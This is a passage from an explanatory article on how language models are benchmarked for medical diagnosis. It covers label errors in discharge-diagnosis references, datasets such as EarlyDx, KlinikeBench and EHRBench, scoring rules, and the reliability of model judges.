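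At one Swiss hospital, the two diagnoses differed for 52 of 515 patients (10.1%). Half of these were wrong diagnoses and half were missed or delayed. *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* found a substantial difference in 12.3% of 755 patients. In US survey data from 2005 to 2010, *Diagnostic discrepancies between emergency department admissions and hospital discharges among older adults* found such a difference in 12.5% of patients aged 65 and over and 8.3% of younger adults. For patients admitted with mental disorders or with endocrine and metabolic diseases, the figure was 26–27%.

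These rates matter for any benchmark that shows a model the admission data and grades it on the discharge diagnosis. The label time, when somebody recorded the reference diagnosis, is then days later than the evidence. The Swiss figure probably understates the problem. Ackfeld and colleagues were looking for diagnoses that the emergency doctors got wrong, so they didn't count a change if the final diagnosis was a complication of the stay or if nobody could reasonably have identified it in the emergency department. A benchmark that only compares the model's answer with the discharge diagnosis counts both kinds of change as errors.

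If a model reads only the 82-year-old woman's emergency file and the reference answer is her kidney infection, it may get no credit for carefully listing several possible causes and asking for a urine test. A model that answers "urinary infection" for every confused old woman gets full credit here, even though it uses little of the information in her file.

Predicting the final diagnosis from early evidence is a reasonable task, since doctors also want their first diagnosis to prove correct. But a low score could mean either that the model diagnoses poorly or that the early record lacks the necessary evidence. Some benchmark builders keep only patients whose emergency and discharge diagnoses agree, which excludes patients whose doctors changed their minds. Another approach is to take the labels from the emergency department and check each one against the early evidence.

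### EarlyDx

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) takes this second approach with 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV that ended in admission. Each record is cut off at the time of admission, so the model gets only what the hospital had recorded by then, including the complaint, vital signs, home medicines, ECGs, scan reports and earlier illnesses. The model has to list the patient's diagnoses in its own words.

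The median emergency stay was about 4.6 hours, so most of the emergency work-up should fall before the cut-off. Yet only 16% of the cases contain any laboratory results from that period, because the database usually dates an admitted patient's results at or after admission. Emergency doctors normally have blood results before they admit a patient, so in EarlyDx the model probably often has less information than the doctor had. Hager and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by adding tests from the day before admission.

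#### Emergency diagnoses as labels

Li and colleagues' labels are the titles of the ICD codes billed for the emergency visit, not the emergency doctors' own wording, although the paper describes them as free text. Trained coders choose up to nine of these codes after the patient leaves the emergency department, separately from the codes for the hospital stay (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*). Keeping the full titles preserves detail. There are 13,172 different titles, and grouping them by the first three characters of the code would leave 2,152 groups. One group, S62, would merge 210 diagnoses that differ in details such as the bone and the side of the body.

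Li and colleagues then removed administrative codes, symptoms and very unspecific diagnoses. If the emergency doctors only suspected a disease and the coders followed the outpatient rule, the bill lists a symptom, which the filter deletes. The confused 82-year-old would then have no label and would drop out of the dataset. MIMIC-IV's emergency module has about 48,000 more visits that led to admission than EarlyDx does, and the filter probably accounts for much of the difference. EarlyDx may therefore be missing many of the patients whose diagnosis was still open at admission, which is the situation it is meant to test.

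#### Checking the labels against the evidence

Next, Li and colleagues had a language model, MiniMax M3, audit all 242,729 remaining labels. It read the admission data together with each label and put the label in one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A specific finding, such as a scan or blood test, directly backs the diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Partially supported | Only indirect evidence, such as an old diagnosis or a home medicine | 37.0% |
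| Unsupported | Nothing in the admission data leads to the diagnosis | 30.4% |

A brain haemorrhage visible on a CT scan is one supported label. A partially supported one is thyroid cancer in a man who came in with trouble swallowing after radiation therapy. The record mentions his cancer only as an earlier diagnosis, and it isn't the new problem. Unsupported labels include those that depend on a later culture or on a scan from another hospital. Some labels may be unsupported only because the input leaves out the blood results.

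Even when the labels come from the emergency visit itself, the early record directly supports only a third of them, and the main score uses only that third. If Li and colleagues had skipped the audit, nearly a third of the reference diagnoses would have been ones that a model could only guess.

Four experts rechecked the auditor's work on 1,000 randomly chosen visits. At least three of the four agreed with the auditor in 76% of cases, and each expert's average kappa with the other three was between 0.51 and 0.64. Under the published review protocol, reviewers see the auditor's verdict as they rate it, which may have raised their agreement. Most of the difficulty is in telling direct evidence from indirect evidence, and the experts also disagreed with one another on this.

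Li and colleagues then rescored the models using only supported labels that at least three experts had confirmed. The ranking of the five models stayed the same, but their scores rose. GPT-5.5's score, for example, rose from 0.375 to 0.430.

#### What the models scored

The test set has 6,975 visits. Precision is the share of a model's diagnoses that match a reference diagnosis, recall is the share of reference diagnoses that the model finds, and F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are. These are the results on supported labels:

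| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on EarlyDx | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| One clinician, on 1,000 visits | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
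| Always the three most common diagnoses | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The clinician's F1 of 0.31 is below GPT-5.5's, which makes it hard to read F1 as a measure of diagnostic skill. If a doctor rightly suspects a clot in the lung and later rules it out, the suspicion counts as an error because the clot isn't on the bill. The bill lists about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, while the clinician named 2.6 and Claude 5.8, so Claude's precision can't exceed about 0.25 even if it finds every billed diagnosis. When Li and colleagues gave Claude five examples of short answers, its F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40, although its recall fell.

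The small Qwen model, trained on 113,814 visits to the same hospital, had the highest F1. It learned to give about 1.2 diagnoses per visit, much as the coders do. With only the patient's demographic details and complaint, it still scored 0.34, close to GLM-5.2's score with the full record. Part of its lead therefore seems to come from having learned which diagnoses this hospital usually bills for a given complaint. Some complaints also contain the answer. In the brain haemorrhage example, the complaint reads "SAH, Transfer", and SAH is the usual abbreviation for that kind of haemorrhage.

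When only each model's first five answers count, Claude finds 81% of the supported labels, GPT-5.5 77% and the trained Qwen model 54%. With a single answer, Qwen finds 51%, the same as GLM-5.2 and 10 points more than Nemotron-550B. Li and colleagues report that the leading models gain 16 to 20 points when five answers count instead of one. That would put Claude and GPT-5.5 at around 60% with one answer, still ahead of Qwen.

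Li and colleagues conclude that models without the extra training mostly copy diagnoses from the record. For 43% of supported labels, the words of the diagnosis already appear in the input. These models found 37–65% of those labels but only 3–31% of the rest, while the clinician did about equally well on both (45% and 48%). These figures conflict with the main results, where recall over all supported labels is 68% for the clinician and 83% for Claude. Overall recall has to lie between the recalls on the two parts, so the two analyses must have counted differently. The models plausibly do worse when the diagnosis isn't written down, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

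For six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke, the clinician found 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude found 85% of the cases, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. In a sample of 200 visits that included 14 recorded cases, it raised 46 warnings. The trained Qwen model missed almost half the cases, but 78% of its warnings were right. The comparison used only one clinician and small samples. It also counted a warning as false whenever the condition was not on the bill, though some of those warnings may have been sensible at the time.

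### Labels from the wrong admission

EarlyDx at least takes each label from the visit it describes. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, November 2026) showed that matching labels to visits can go wrong. It audited a released dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 MIMIC patients, with labels for eight conditions such as pneumonia, fracture and lung cancer.

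The dataset came without a full account of how its builders made the labels, so Bui and colleagues tried to rebuild them from the original ICD codes. One rule reproduced every label for all but two patients. The builders had taken the codes from a single admission of each patient, searched the code titles for keywords, and copied the result to all of that patient's X-rays, including some taken years apart.

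As a result, only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission. The rest had labels from an earlier admission (31.9%) or a later one (32.0%). Patients often had the same conditions at each admission, so labels from another admission weren't always wrong. When Bui and colleagues applied the same rule to the right admission, at least one label changed for 10,707 X-rays (36.8%).

The keywords caused further errors. For lung cancer, the rule accepted a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, and only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a primary cancer of the lung or its airways. The diagnosis title that most often triggered the "fracture" label was "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture".

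The audit concerns classifiers, programs trained to give a yes or no for each condition, not language models. The copied labels made them look far better than they were. When X-rays of the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data, classifiers that used only age, vital signs and similar data scored 0.791 on F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. A simple lookup table that matched the patient's data and copied the label scored 0.788. When each patient's X-rays were kept entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the classifiers' score fell to 0.280, about the same as answering "yes" every time.

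The same fault can arise in a language-model benchmark, because it happens before any model is involved. MIMIC-IV has one identifier for the patient and another for the hospital stay, and its admitted patients average about 2.4 stays each. A benchmark developer who links notes to diagnoses by patient instead of by stay can pair the history from a pneumonia admission with the diagnosis from a later admission for a hip fracture. A keyword search used to assign the diagnosis can also match a disease that the notes mention only in the family history or in a record of vaccination.

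Wrong labels would mostly lower the score of a language model used without further training, though, because it has no record of these patients to draw on. A model trained on part of the same dataset could gain from wrong labels, as the classifiers did, if the same patients appear in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping all of a patient's visits in one part or the other.

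The corrected labels still don't always match the diseases a patient had, because Bui and colleagues treat a missing code as the absence of the disease. They cite an estimate that coders under-recorded the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III, the previous version of the database, by up to 35%.

### How wrong labels change a score

A short calculation shows how much label errors can matter. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *e* the share of reference diagnoses that are wrong, and *q* the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong label. The model scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong in the same way:

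observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*eq*

For a model that is right 95% of the time, with 10% wrong labels and *q* = 0.2, the first part is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the second is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.001. The observed score is 85.6%, more than nine points below the model's true accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets the same score if only 5% of the labels are wrong. Calculating a model's accuracy from its score therefore requires an estimate of the label error.

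The formula holds if each case has one true diagnosis, the scoring adds no errors, and wrong labels are as common among the cases the model gets right as among those it gets wrong. The last condition is the doubtful one, since a case that misleads the doctors may well mislead the model. Suppose all of the model's 5% wrong answers fall on cases with wrong labels. The other wrong labels then lower its score by five points, and with *q* = 0.2 it scores 91%. If those wrong answers also match the doctors' wrong diagnoses, it scores 95%.

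In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on MedCalc-Bench, which tests the calculation of medical scores. Its builders had made some of the labels with the help of a language model. The audit found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate, and that scoring against these labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. The formula gives about the same range for models with a true accuracy between 60% and 85%, if a wrong calculation almost never matches a wrong label by chance. Chance matches should be more common in diagnosis, which has fewer plausible answers than arithmetic.

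### For and against discharge diagnoses

The argument for discharge diagnoses is largely practical. The doctors who write them were responsible for the patient, saw how the illness developed, and had more evidence than was available on the first day. The diagnoses also already exist for nearly every stay, whereas recruiting a panel to read even a tenth of MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries would be a huge job.

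A discharge diagnosis is still an opinion. Ackfeld and colleagues use it as their reference but state that it isn't a validated gold standard. Studies that compare it with emergency diagnoses measure how often the diagnosis changed. If the ward team repeats an emergency doctor's mistake, the two diagnoses agree and these studies don't count the mistake.

A further weakness of benchmarks made from discharge summaries is that the doctor who wrote the history already had a diagnosis in mind. If that diagnosis is wrong, the history may still favour it, because the doctor will have chosen the details that seemed relevant. A model that follows this history will tend to repeat the mistake and be marked correct. This makes *q* in the formula much higher than it would be by chance, and wrong labels no longer fall evenly across the model's right and wrong answers.

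The discharge diagnosis is probably the best reference available in large numbers for a test that shows the whole record. If the test stops at admission, the diagnosis needs a check like the one in EarlyDx, or else the score includes diagnoses that nobody could have made yet. In both cases, experts could review a random sample of the labels against the full record. If they found 20 wrong labels among 200, the true error rate would probably be between about 6% and 15%. Although that range is wide, readers could use it to judge whether falling a few points short of a perfect score is meaningful.

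## How a model's answer is scored

Even when the reference diagnosis is correct, someone has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. For example, the diagnosis in the discharge summary might be "perforated appendicitis with abscess" and the model's answer "complicated appendicitis". Doctors call appendicitis complicated when the appendix has burst, its tissue has died or an abscess has formed, so the answer is correct, but it leaves out the abscess, which surgeons often treat with antibiotics and a drain before considering surgery.

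Depending on the scoring rule, this answer can earn full marks or nothing:

| Scoring rule | Result for "complicated appendicitis" |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Correct, if only one option is a kind of appendicitis |
| Exact ICD code | Wrong |
| ICD category | Probably correct |
| Top five | Correct, if it counts as a match and is among the model's first five answers |
| Precision and recall | F1 of 0.8 or 0.4 in the example below |
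| Doctor's rating from 1 to 5 | Perhaps 4 |
| Model judge | Depends on the judge's instructions |

### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice test might list "perforated appendicitis with abscess" alongside a kidney stone, Crohn's disease and a twisted ovary. A model that had identified only appendicitis would pick the right option and also get credit for the perforation and the abscess. A random guess among the four options would be right a quarter of the time.

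*ROUNDS* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free-text answers on the same cases from five datasets. Without the options, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 14.5 to 26.2 percentage points lower. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell by 21 to 42 points, including a drop from 86% to 44% on one dataset. Some of the loss may come from the marking, because a correct free-text answer can fail to match the reference answer. Still, the options clearly help a lot, and doctors don't have them when diagnosing a patient.

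### Matching ICD codes

A computer can score free-text diagnoses by matching them to ICD codes. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an early example, uses MIMIC-IV hospital stays from many specialties. The model lists a patient's discharge diagnoses, either as ICD codes or in plain words. For each diagnosis in plain words, a program looks for the code whose official definition is closest in meaning. It then compares the model's codes with the billed codes at five levels of detail.

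ICD has no code called "complicated appendicitis". If the program settles on K35.80, "unspecified acute appendicitis", the comparison looks like this:

| Level | Reference diagnosis | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Diseases of the digestive system | Diseases of the digestive system | Yes |
| Category group | Diseases of the appendix | Diseases of the appendix | Yes |
| Category | K35, acute appendicitis | K35, acute appendicitis | Yes |
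| Subcategory | K35.3, with localised peritonitis | K35.8, other and unspecified | No |
| Full code | K35.33, with perforation and abscess | K35.80, unspecified | No |

The program that matches the model's answer to a diagnosis code could just as easily choose K37, "unspecified appendicitis", and the answer would then be marked wrong at the category level too. It could also choose K35.33, which would give the model credit for an abscess it never mentioned. The score therefore depends partly on a matching step unrelated to medicine.

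Ma and colleagues report all five levels because a model may find the right chapter (of 21) but miss the right category group (of 283). The chapter level is very lenient. All four diseases in Hager's abdominal dataset belong to the digestive chapter, so a program that always answers "appendicitis" would score 100% at that level.

Coarser codes can also separate diagnoses that a doctor would consider one illness. In the case of the confused 82-year-old woman, sepsis is in the chapter on infections, while a kidney infection is in the chapter on the urinary and genital organs. A model that answers with one when the bill lists only the other gets no credit at any level.

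### Lists of diagnoses

Scoring only one answer ignores the rest of a differential diagnosis, so many researchers count a case as correct if the reference diagnosis is among the model's first *k* answers, with *k* usually three, five or ten. Suppose the model lists Crohn's disease first and complicated appendicitis second, and the scorer accepts only the second as a match for the reference diagnosis. The model then fails with *k* = 1 and passes with *k* = 5. Some researchers instead use the reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the match is in first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third.

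A top-five score doesn't measure whether the four answers besides the correct one are sensible. A model that lists the correct diagnosis with four far-fetched diseases scores the same as one that lists it with four reasonable alternatives.

When a patient has several recorded diagnoses, researchers usually use precision and recall. Say the patient with appendicitis also has asthma, and the model lists complicated appendicitis, asthma and dehydration. If "complicated appendicitis" counts as a match, two of the model's three answers are right, so precision is 0.67, and it has found both recorded diagnoses, so recall is 1. F1 is then 0.8. If it doesn't count, precision is 0.33, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.4, half what it was with the match.

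Ma and colleagues pool the diagnoses of all patients before calculating these figures. A patient with fourteen diagnoses therefore affects the result far more than a patient with one, and in billing data many of the fourteen will be old conditions such as high blood pressure.

### Ratings by doctors

A doctor can give partial credit, and would probably score "complicated appendicitis" 4 out of 5. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, two senior clinicians rated the decisions of several models and agreed well (kappa 0.66 to 0.85). DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.19 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 4.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

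An average like 4.19 is hard to interpret, because a model that is slightly vague about every patient can have the same average as one that is perfect for most patients and dangerously wrong for a few. Researchers can avoid this by setting a pass mark. In SDBench, a model judge rates each diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a rating of 4 or higher counts as correct. But then the difference between a 3 and a 4 decides whether a diagnosis counts as correct, and raters are likely to disagree about that difference.

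Doctors also disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74–77% of the time. These were general clinical questions, not diagnoses, but the result is a reason not to expect a model judge to agree with any one doctor 95% of the time.

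### Model judges

Few research groups can pay doctors to read thousands of answers, so most use a model judge, which is typically given the answer, the reference diagnosis and a set of instructions. If the reference diagnosis is appendicitis with specific complications, the answer "complicated appendicitis" should pass when the instructions require only the same disease, but fail when they require every complication that changes the treatment.

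Older automatic methods, which count shared words or compare the general meaning of two texts, agree poorly with expert scores for medical reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports correlations from −0.17 to 0.45 for several of them, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A model judge did no better on its own (0.01 to 0.27), but when the researchers also gave it reasoning written by experts, the correlation rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. A judge's accuracy apparently depends more on good reference material than on its own medical knowledge.

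To validate a judge, researchers have doctors mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts, then compare the judge's agreement with the doctors to the doctors' agreement with each other. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, did this with 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists made their own diagnosis for each case and then rated a model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. A "jury" of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) rated the same diagnoses. The jury saw the panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the patient's file.

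The models were stricter than the doctors, with mean ratings of 2.5 to 3.3 on the various scales, against 3.0 to 3.7 for the panels. They gave exactly the same rating as the panel only 20–32% of the time. Exact agreement between doctors was also low. When other specialists re-rated 30 of the diagnoses, they matched the first panel's exact rating 30–37% of the time.

The jury did much better at ranking. When Rouillard and colleagues ranked eight diagnosing systems by their average scores, the jury and the panels agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs. The researchers also corrected for the jury's strictness by converting each of its ratings to the one that panels tended to give, without reversing the order of any two ratings. A strict judge can evidently rank models well while scoring them all too low. This matters little when comparing models but a great deal when claiming that a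 model is right 80% of the time.

They also looked for dangerous mistakes, where the panel thought a diagnosis would harm the patient but the judge rated it at least three points safer. The jury made this mistake for 4.2% of the harmful diagnoses and the second group of specialists for 16.7%. The specialists re-rated only 30 diagnoses, so their figure reflects at most five mistakes and isn't good evidence that the jury is safer. Some disagreements had causes other than a mistake by the jury. In one case, the panel marked an answer down for omitting tuberculosis, though the answer included it. In another, the panel's rating depended on the patient's age, which the jury didn't have.

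Using three models as judges helped less than one might expect, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes and so don't give independent opinions. At least one judge made a dangerous mistake in eight cases, and in five of those, at least two of the three made the same one.

Rouillard and colleagues cite a Rwandan study in which the best language-model judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and performed markedly worse on Kinyarwanda text. A judge that works in one hospital and language needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

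### Judges from the same family

A model judge may favour answers from models by the same developer. These models write in a similar style and may have learned the same medical errors, so the judge may mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one.

Rouillard and colleagues tested whether judges give higher ratings to models from their own developer by comparing ratings of the same cases by judges from different developers. Sharing a developer with the judge raised a model's rating by an estimated 0.041 points at most on the five-point scale. All four estimates are above zero, and the range for the diagnosis rating is 0.000 to 0.082, so there may be a slight preference, but it would be far too small to affect a ranking.

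That result is reassuring for judges that are given an expert's diagnosis and reasoning, but a judge given less information has more room for favouritism. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini is both the judge and one of the seven models tested, and it is given the answer options but not told which is correct. Two resident physicians checked 70 of its verdicts and agreed with 78.9% of those on its own answers and 81.0% of those on other models' answers.

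This check is weak, because only ten of the 70 answers came from GPT-5-mini. Equal agreement can also hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. A judge that wrongly passes a fifth of its own answers and wrongly fails a fifth of its competitors' would agree with the doctors 80% of the time on both sets.

### Doctors and model judges in Beijing

In July 2026, Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported a comparison in which doctors and AI judges chose different winners (*首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成*). Beijing Friendship Hospital, Beijing Tongren Hospital and other institutions gave five models real, de-identified cases from seven departments, including cardiology, neurology and oncology. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, all old by then. More than 400 doctors rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and AI models also rated them.

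Li Jian, an interventional radiologist on the team, blamed the disagreement on the AI judges' reliance on standard answers. For chest pain, a cardiologist first thinks of coronary disease, a lung specialist thinks of a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor does an ECG at once. All three responses are reasonable, but a judge with one standard answer will accept only one.

That may well be part of the reason, but ratings also differed between senior and junior doctors and between regions, so another group of 400 doctors might have chosen a different winner. Beijing Daily doesn't name either winner or give any scores, and the top models may have been nearly tied.

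Other researchers have found that doctors and model judges agree. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), which tests decisions over several stages of a patient's care, GPT-4 and human experts judged answers by the same criteria, and both ranked DeepSeek-V3 first. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians also used the judge's criteria to sort answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, and they agreed with the judge 93.1% of the time. Doctors and models probably agree more when somebody has already decided what a good answer must contain. Setting criteria in advance makes the scores more consistent, but the criteria may still be wrong.

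### Scoring the whole consultation

All these rules score only the diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scores the questions and actions that led to it. Clinicians in Canada and China wrote its 333 cases rather than taking them from hospital records. For each case, a clinician started from a disease, chose findings that fit it and wrote a patient who had them. The model under test talks to a patient simulator, a language model that answers as the patient, and can also look up records, order tests and make referrals.

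A model passes a case only if it meets four conditions. It must name the correct diagnosis or an accepted alternative, ask about every topic the clinician marked as essential, complete every required action, and get the specified details of those actions right. A typical case has four essential topics and five required actions. The results for some of the 31 models are as follows:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions completed | Essential topics covered | Passed on everything |
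|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6-astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |

Much of the drop from 90.7% to 29.4% arises because a case passes only if the model meets every requirement. A model that completes each of five required actions 85% of the time, independently, completes all five in only 44% of cases. If it covers each of four topics 90% of the time, it covers all four in 66%. Multiplying these two figures by a diagnostic accuracy of 90.7% gives 26%, close to Claude Opus 5's actual result of 29.4%. The model could therefore have a low pass rate while doing most of what the clinicians wanted in most cases.

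GPT-5.3-codex named the right disease in 84.4% of cases but completed the required actions in fewer than 10%. A score based on the diagnosis alone would place it ahead of Gemini-3.8-flash, although it seems to skip much of the work-up needed to confirm a diagnosis in a real patient.

Not every missed action is clearly a medical failing. The scoring program checks that the model called each required tool, whether or not the call returned anything useful, and some laboratory requests return "not available". The limit on the number of steps also affects the pass rate. On a sample of 50 cases, Grok-4.7 passed 22% with the usual limit and 50% when Fang and colleagues raised it to 45 steps, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. Oddly, its pass rate fell to 30% when they removed the limit.

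The choice of judge also affects the result. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini decides whether the model asked about each topic. When Fang and colleagues had Gemini-3.5-flash judge the same 50 conversations, GPT-6-astra's pass rate fell from 30% to 20% and it lost first place to Claude Opus 5.5. The Gemini judge was stricter, but it doesn't appear to have favoured Gemini models, since Gemini-3.8-flash's pass rate also fell, from 20% to 12%. Changing the patient simulator made a bigger difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 8% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini as the patient and 24% with GPT-5.4, although these were new conversations, so chance played a part.

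A model can also pass despite a poor consultation. A small model that Fang and colleagues had trained on the benchmark met the conditions in a case of a dangerous heart rhythm, even though some of what it told the patient was garbled. The comparison includes only models, so nobody knows how many cases a good doctor would pass. A doctor who reached the diagnosis by a different but equally sensible route would also fail.

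### A score defined as an area

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) also wanted a score that reflects the whole process. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, they tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous topics. Medical students compared the replies with the answer key.

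The models did much better at the end of a case than at the beginning. According to the news service HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis and fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis. Rao said the models struggle at the open-ended start of a case, when there is little information.

The gap between differentials and final diagnoses depends heavily on the scoring rule. A reply counts as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets at least one wrong, and so fails, about 65% of the time. A question with a single correct diagnosis is much easier to pass. In Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis of accuracy, differentials score about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses, which is still a real weakness but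 only about half the gap that the failure rates suggest. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores.

Rao and colleagues introduced the PrIME-LLM score to combine a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question. They draw five axes from a central point, 72 degrees apart, and mark the model's accuracy on one kind of question along each. Joining the marks forms a pentagon, and the score is its area divided by the area for a model with 100% accuracy on every axis.

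The formula is simpler than the picture. Two neighbouring axes with accuracies *r*₁ and *r*₂ enclose a triangle with an area of ½ *r*₁*r*₂ sin 72°. The full-size figure has five triangles of ½ sin 72° each, so the sine cancels out:

score = (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5

The accuracies used in the formula must include partial credit, unlike the failure rates. A model with 20% on differentials and 100% on everything else would score (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68, but Grok 4 scored 0.78.

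Rao and colleagues argue that their score, PrIME-LLM, shows differences between models that plain accuracy hides, because accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90 while PrIME-LLM ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with the same accuracy on all five axes scores the square of that accuracy, so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. Rao and colleagues are inconsistent about which model was weakest, naming Gemini 1.5 Flash in one place and Claude 3.5 Haiku in another.

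The order of the axes affects the score because the formula multiplies only the accuracies of neighbouring axes. The published order is differential, tests, final diagnosis, treatment, miscellaneous. A model with 40% on differentials and tests, which are neighbours, and 100% on the rest scores 0.592. If the 40% scores are instead on differentials and final diagnoses, which are not neighbours, the model scores 0.52. The average accuracy is 76% in both cases, and the two scores would be swapped if tests and final diagnosis switched places in the order.

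Five axes can be arranged in 12 ways. For a more even model, with accuracies of 50%, 70%, 100%, 90% and 90%, the score ranges from 0.618 to 0.646 depending on the arrangement. This difference is large enough to reorder nearly tied models, as several of the leaders were. Averaging the products of all ten pairs of axes, instead of only the five neighbouring pairs, would remove the problem. The score would still penalise uneven performance, and both models with 76% would score 0.556.

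## Tests that show the whole record at once

In the most common design, the model gets all the fields of a case in one message and replies with a diagnosis. Hager and colleagues' dataset of four abdominal diseases includes a version of this design. Such tests are easy to set up and run because each case needs only one reply and nobody has to build a simulated patient or hospital.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) reran that version in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* and likened the model to a second reader, who interprets evidence that the treating doctors have already selected and collected. Hospitals need second readers, so the test is useful. A high score is good evidence that a model can combine a history, dozens of blood results and a CT report into one explanation.

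A benchmark that shows the whole record at once does little to test whether the model would have thought to order the right medical tests, because the treating doctors already chose them. A model that would have ordered only a brain scan for a confused 82-year-old woman can still get full marks once it reads her urine culture.

A test that shows the whole record at once also can't measure whether a model would answer too early, because the model has all the evidence before it replies. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 11 models received 1,035 cases piece by piece. More than 55% of their answers came within the first two turns, before they had seen enough evidence.

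Even a whole record can have gaps, because the doctor who writes a discharge summary chooses its contents afterwards and may leave out distracting findings, rival explanations and doubts, as Schwethelm and colleagues point out. The record can also include late findings, such as an examination from the day of discharge. When Schwethelm and colleagues rebuilt Hager's cases without these late examinations, every model did as well as before or better, so late findings probably hadn't inflated the original scores much.

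### Nearly a million questions from coded records

Xie, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EHRBench*, automated almost the whole construction of a benchmark. They used MIMIC-IV, its predecessor MIMIC-III, and PROMOTE, a private dataset from Emory Healthcare in the United States. From each hospital stay they kept only the coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. They then made the questions as follows:

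1. A small medical language model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, reads the entries for a stay and picks out a relation between two of them, such as "insulin treats hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar). It also picks a few other entries as background, such as a tracheostomy.
2. A program looks up the relation in SemMedDB, a database of statements that software has extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. It keeps the relation only if the database supports it and contains no statement against it.
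3. The language model suggests wrong answers, or the program takes them from other patients' records. For the insulin question, these include furosemide and magnesium sulphate.
4. The program looks up the wrong answers too. It deletes any that the database links to the patient's conditions, since they might also be right, and drops the question if fewer than three remain.
5. Each surviving relation becomes up to 16 questions: four wordings with four options, five with five options, six with six options, and one open question.

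The result is 960,067 questions. If most relations yield the full 16, there are only about 60,000 different ones underneath.

The questions cover three tasks. In the treatment task, the model chooses a drug or procedure that the patient received. In the prognosis task, it chooses a diagnosis from the patient's next stay. In the diagnosis task, the program hides one of the coded diagnoses and the model has to pick it out, given some of the others. Xie and colleagues tested 31 models on a fixed subset of the multiple-choice questions:

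| Task | Average of 31 models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 69.3% | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Diagnosis | 55.0% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
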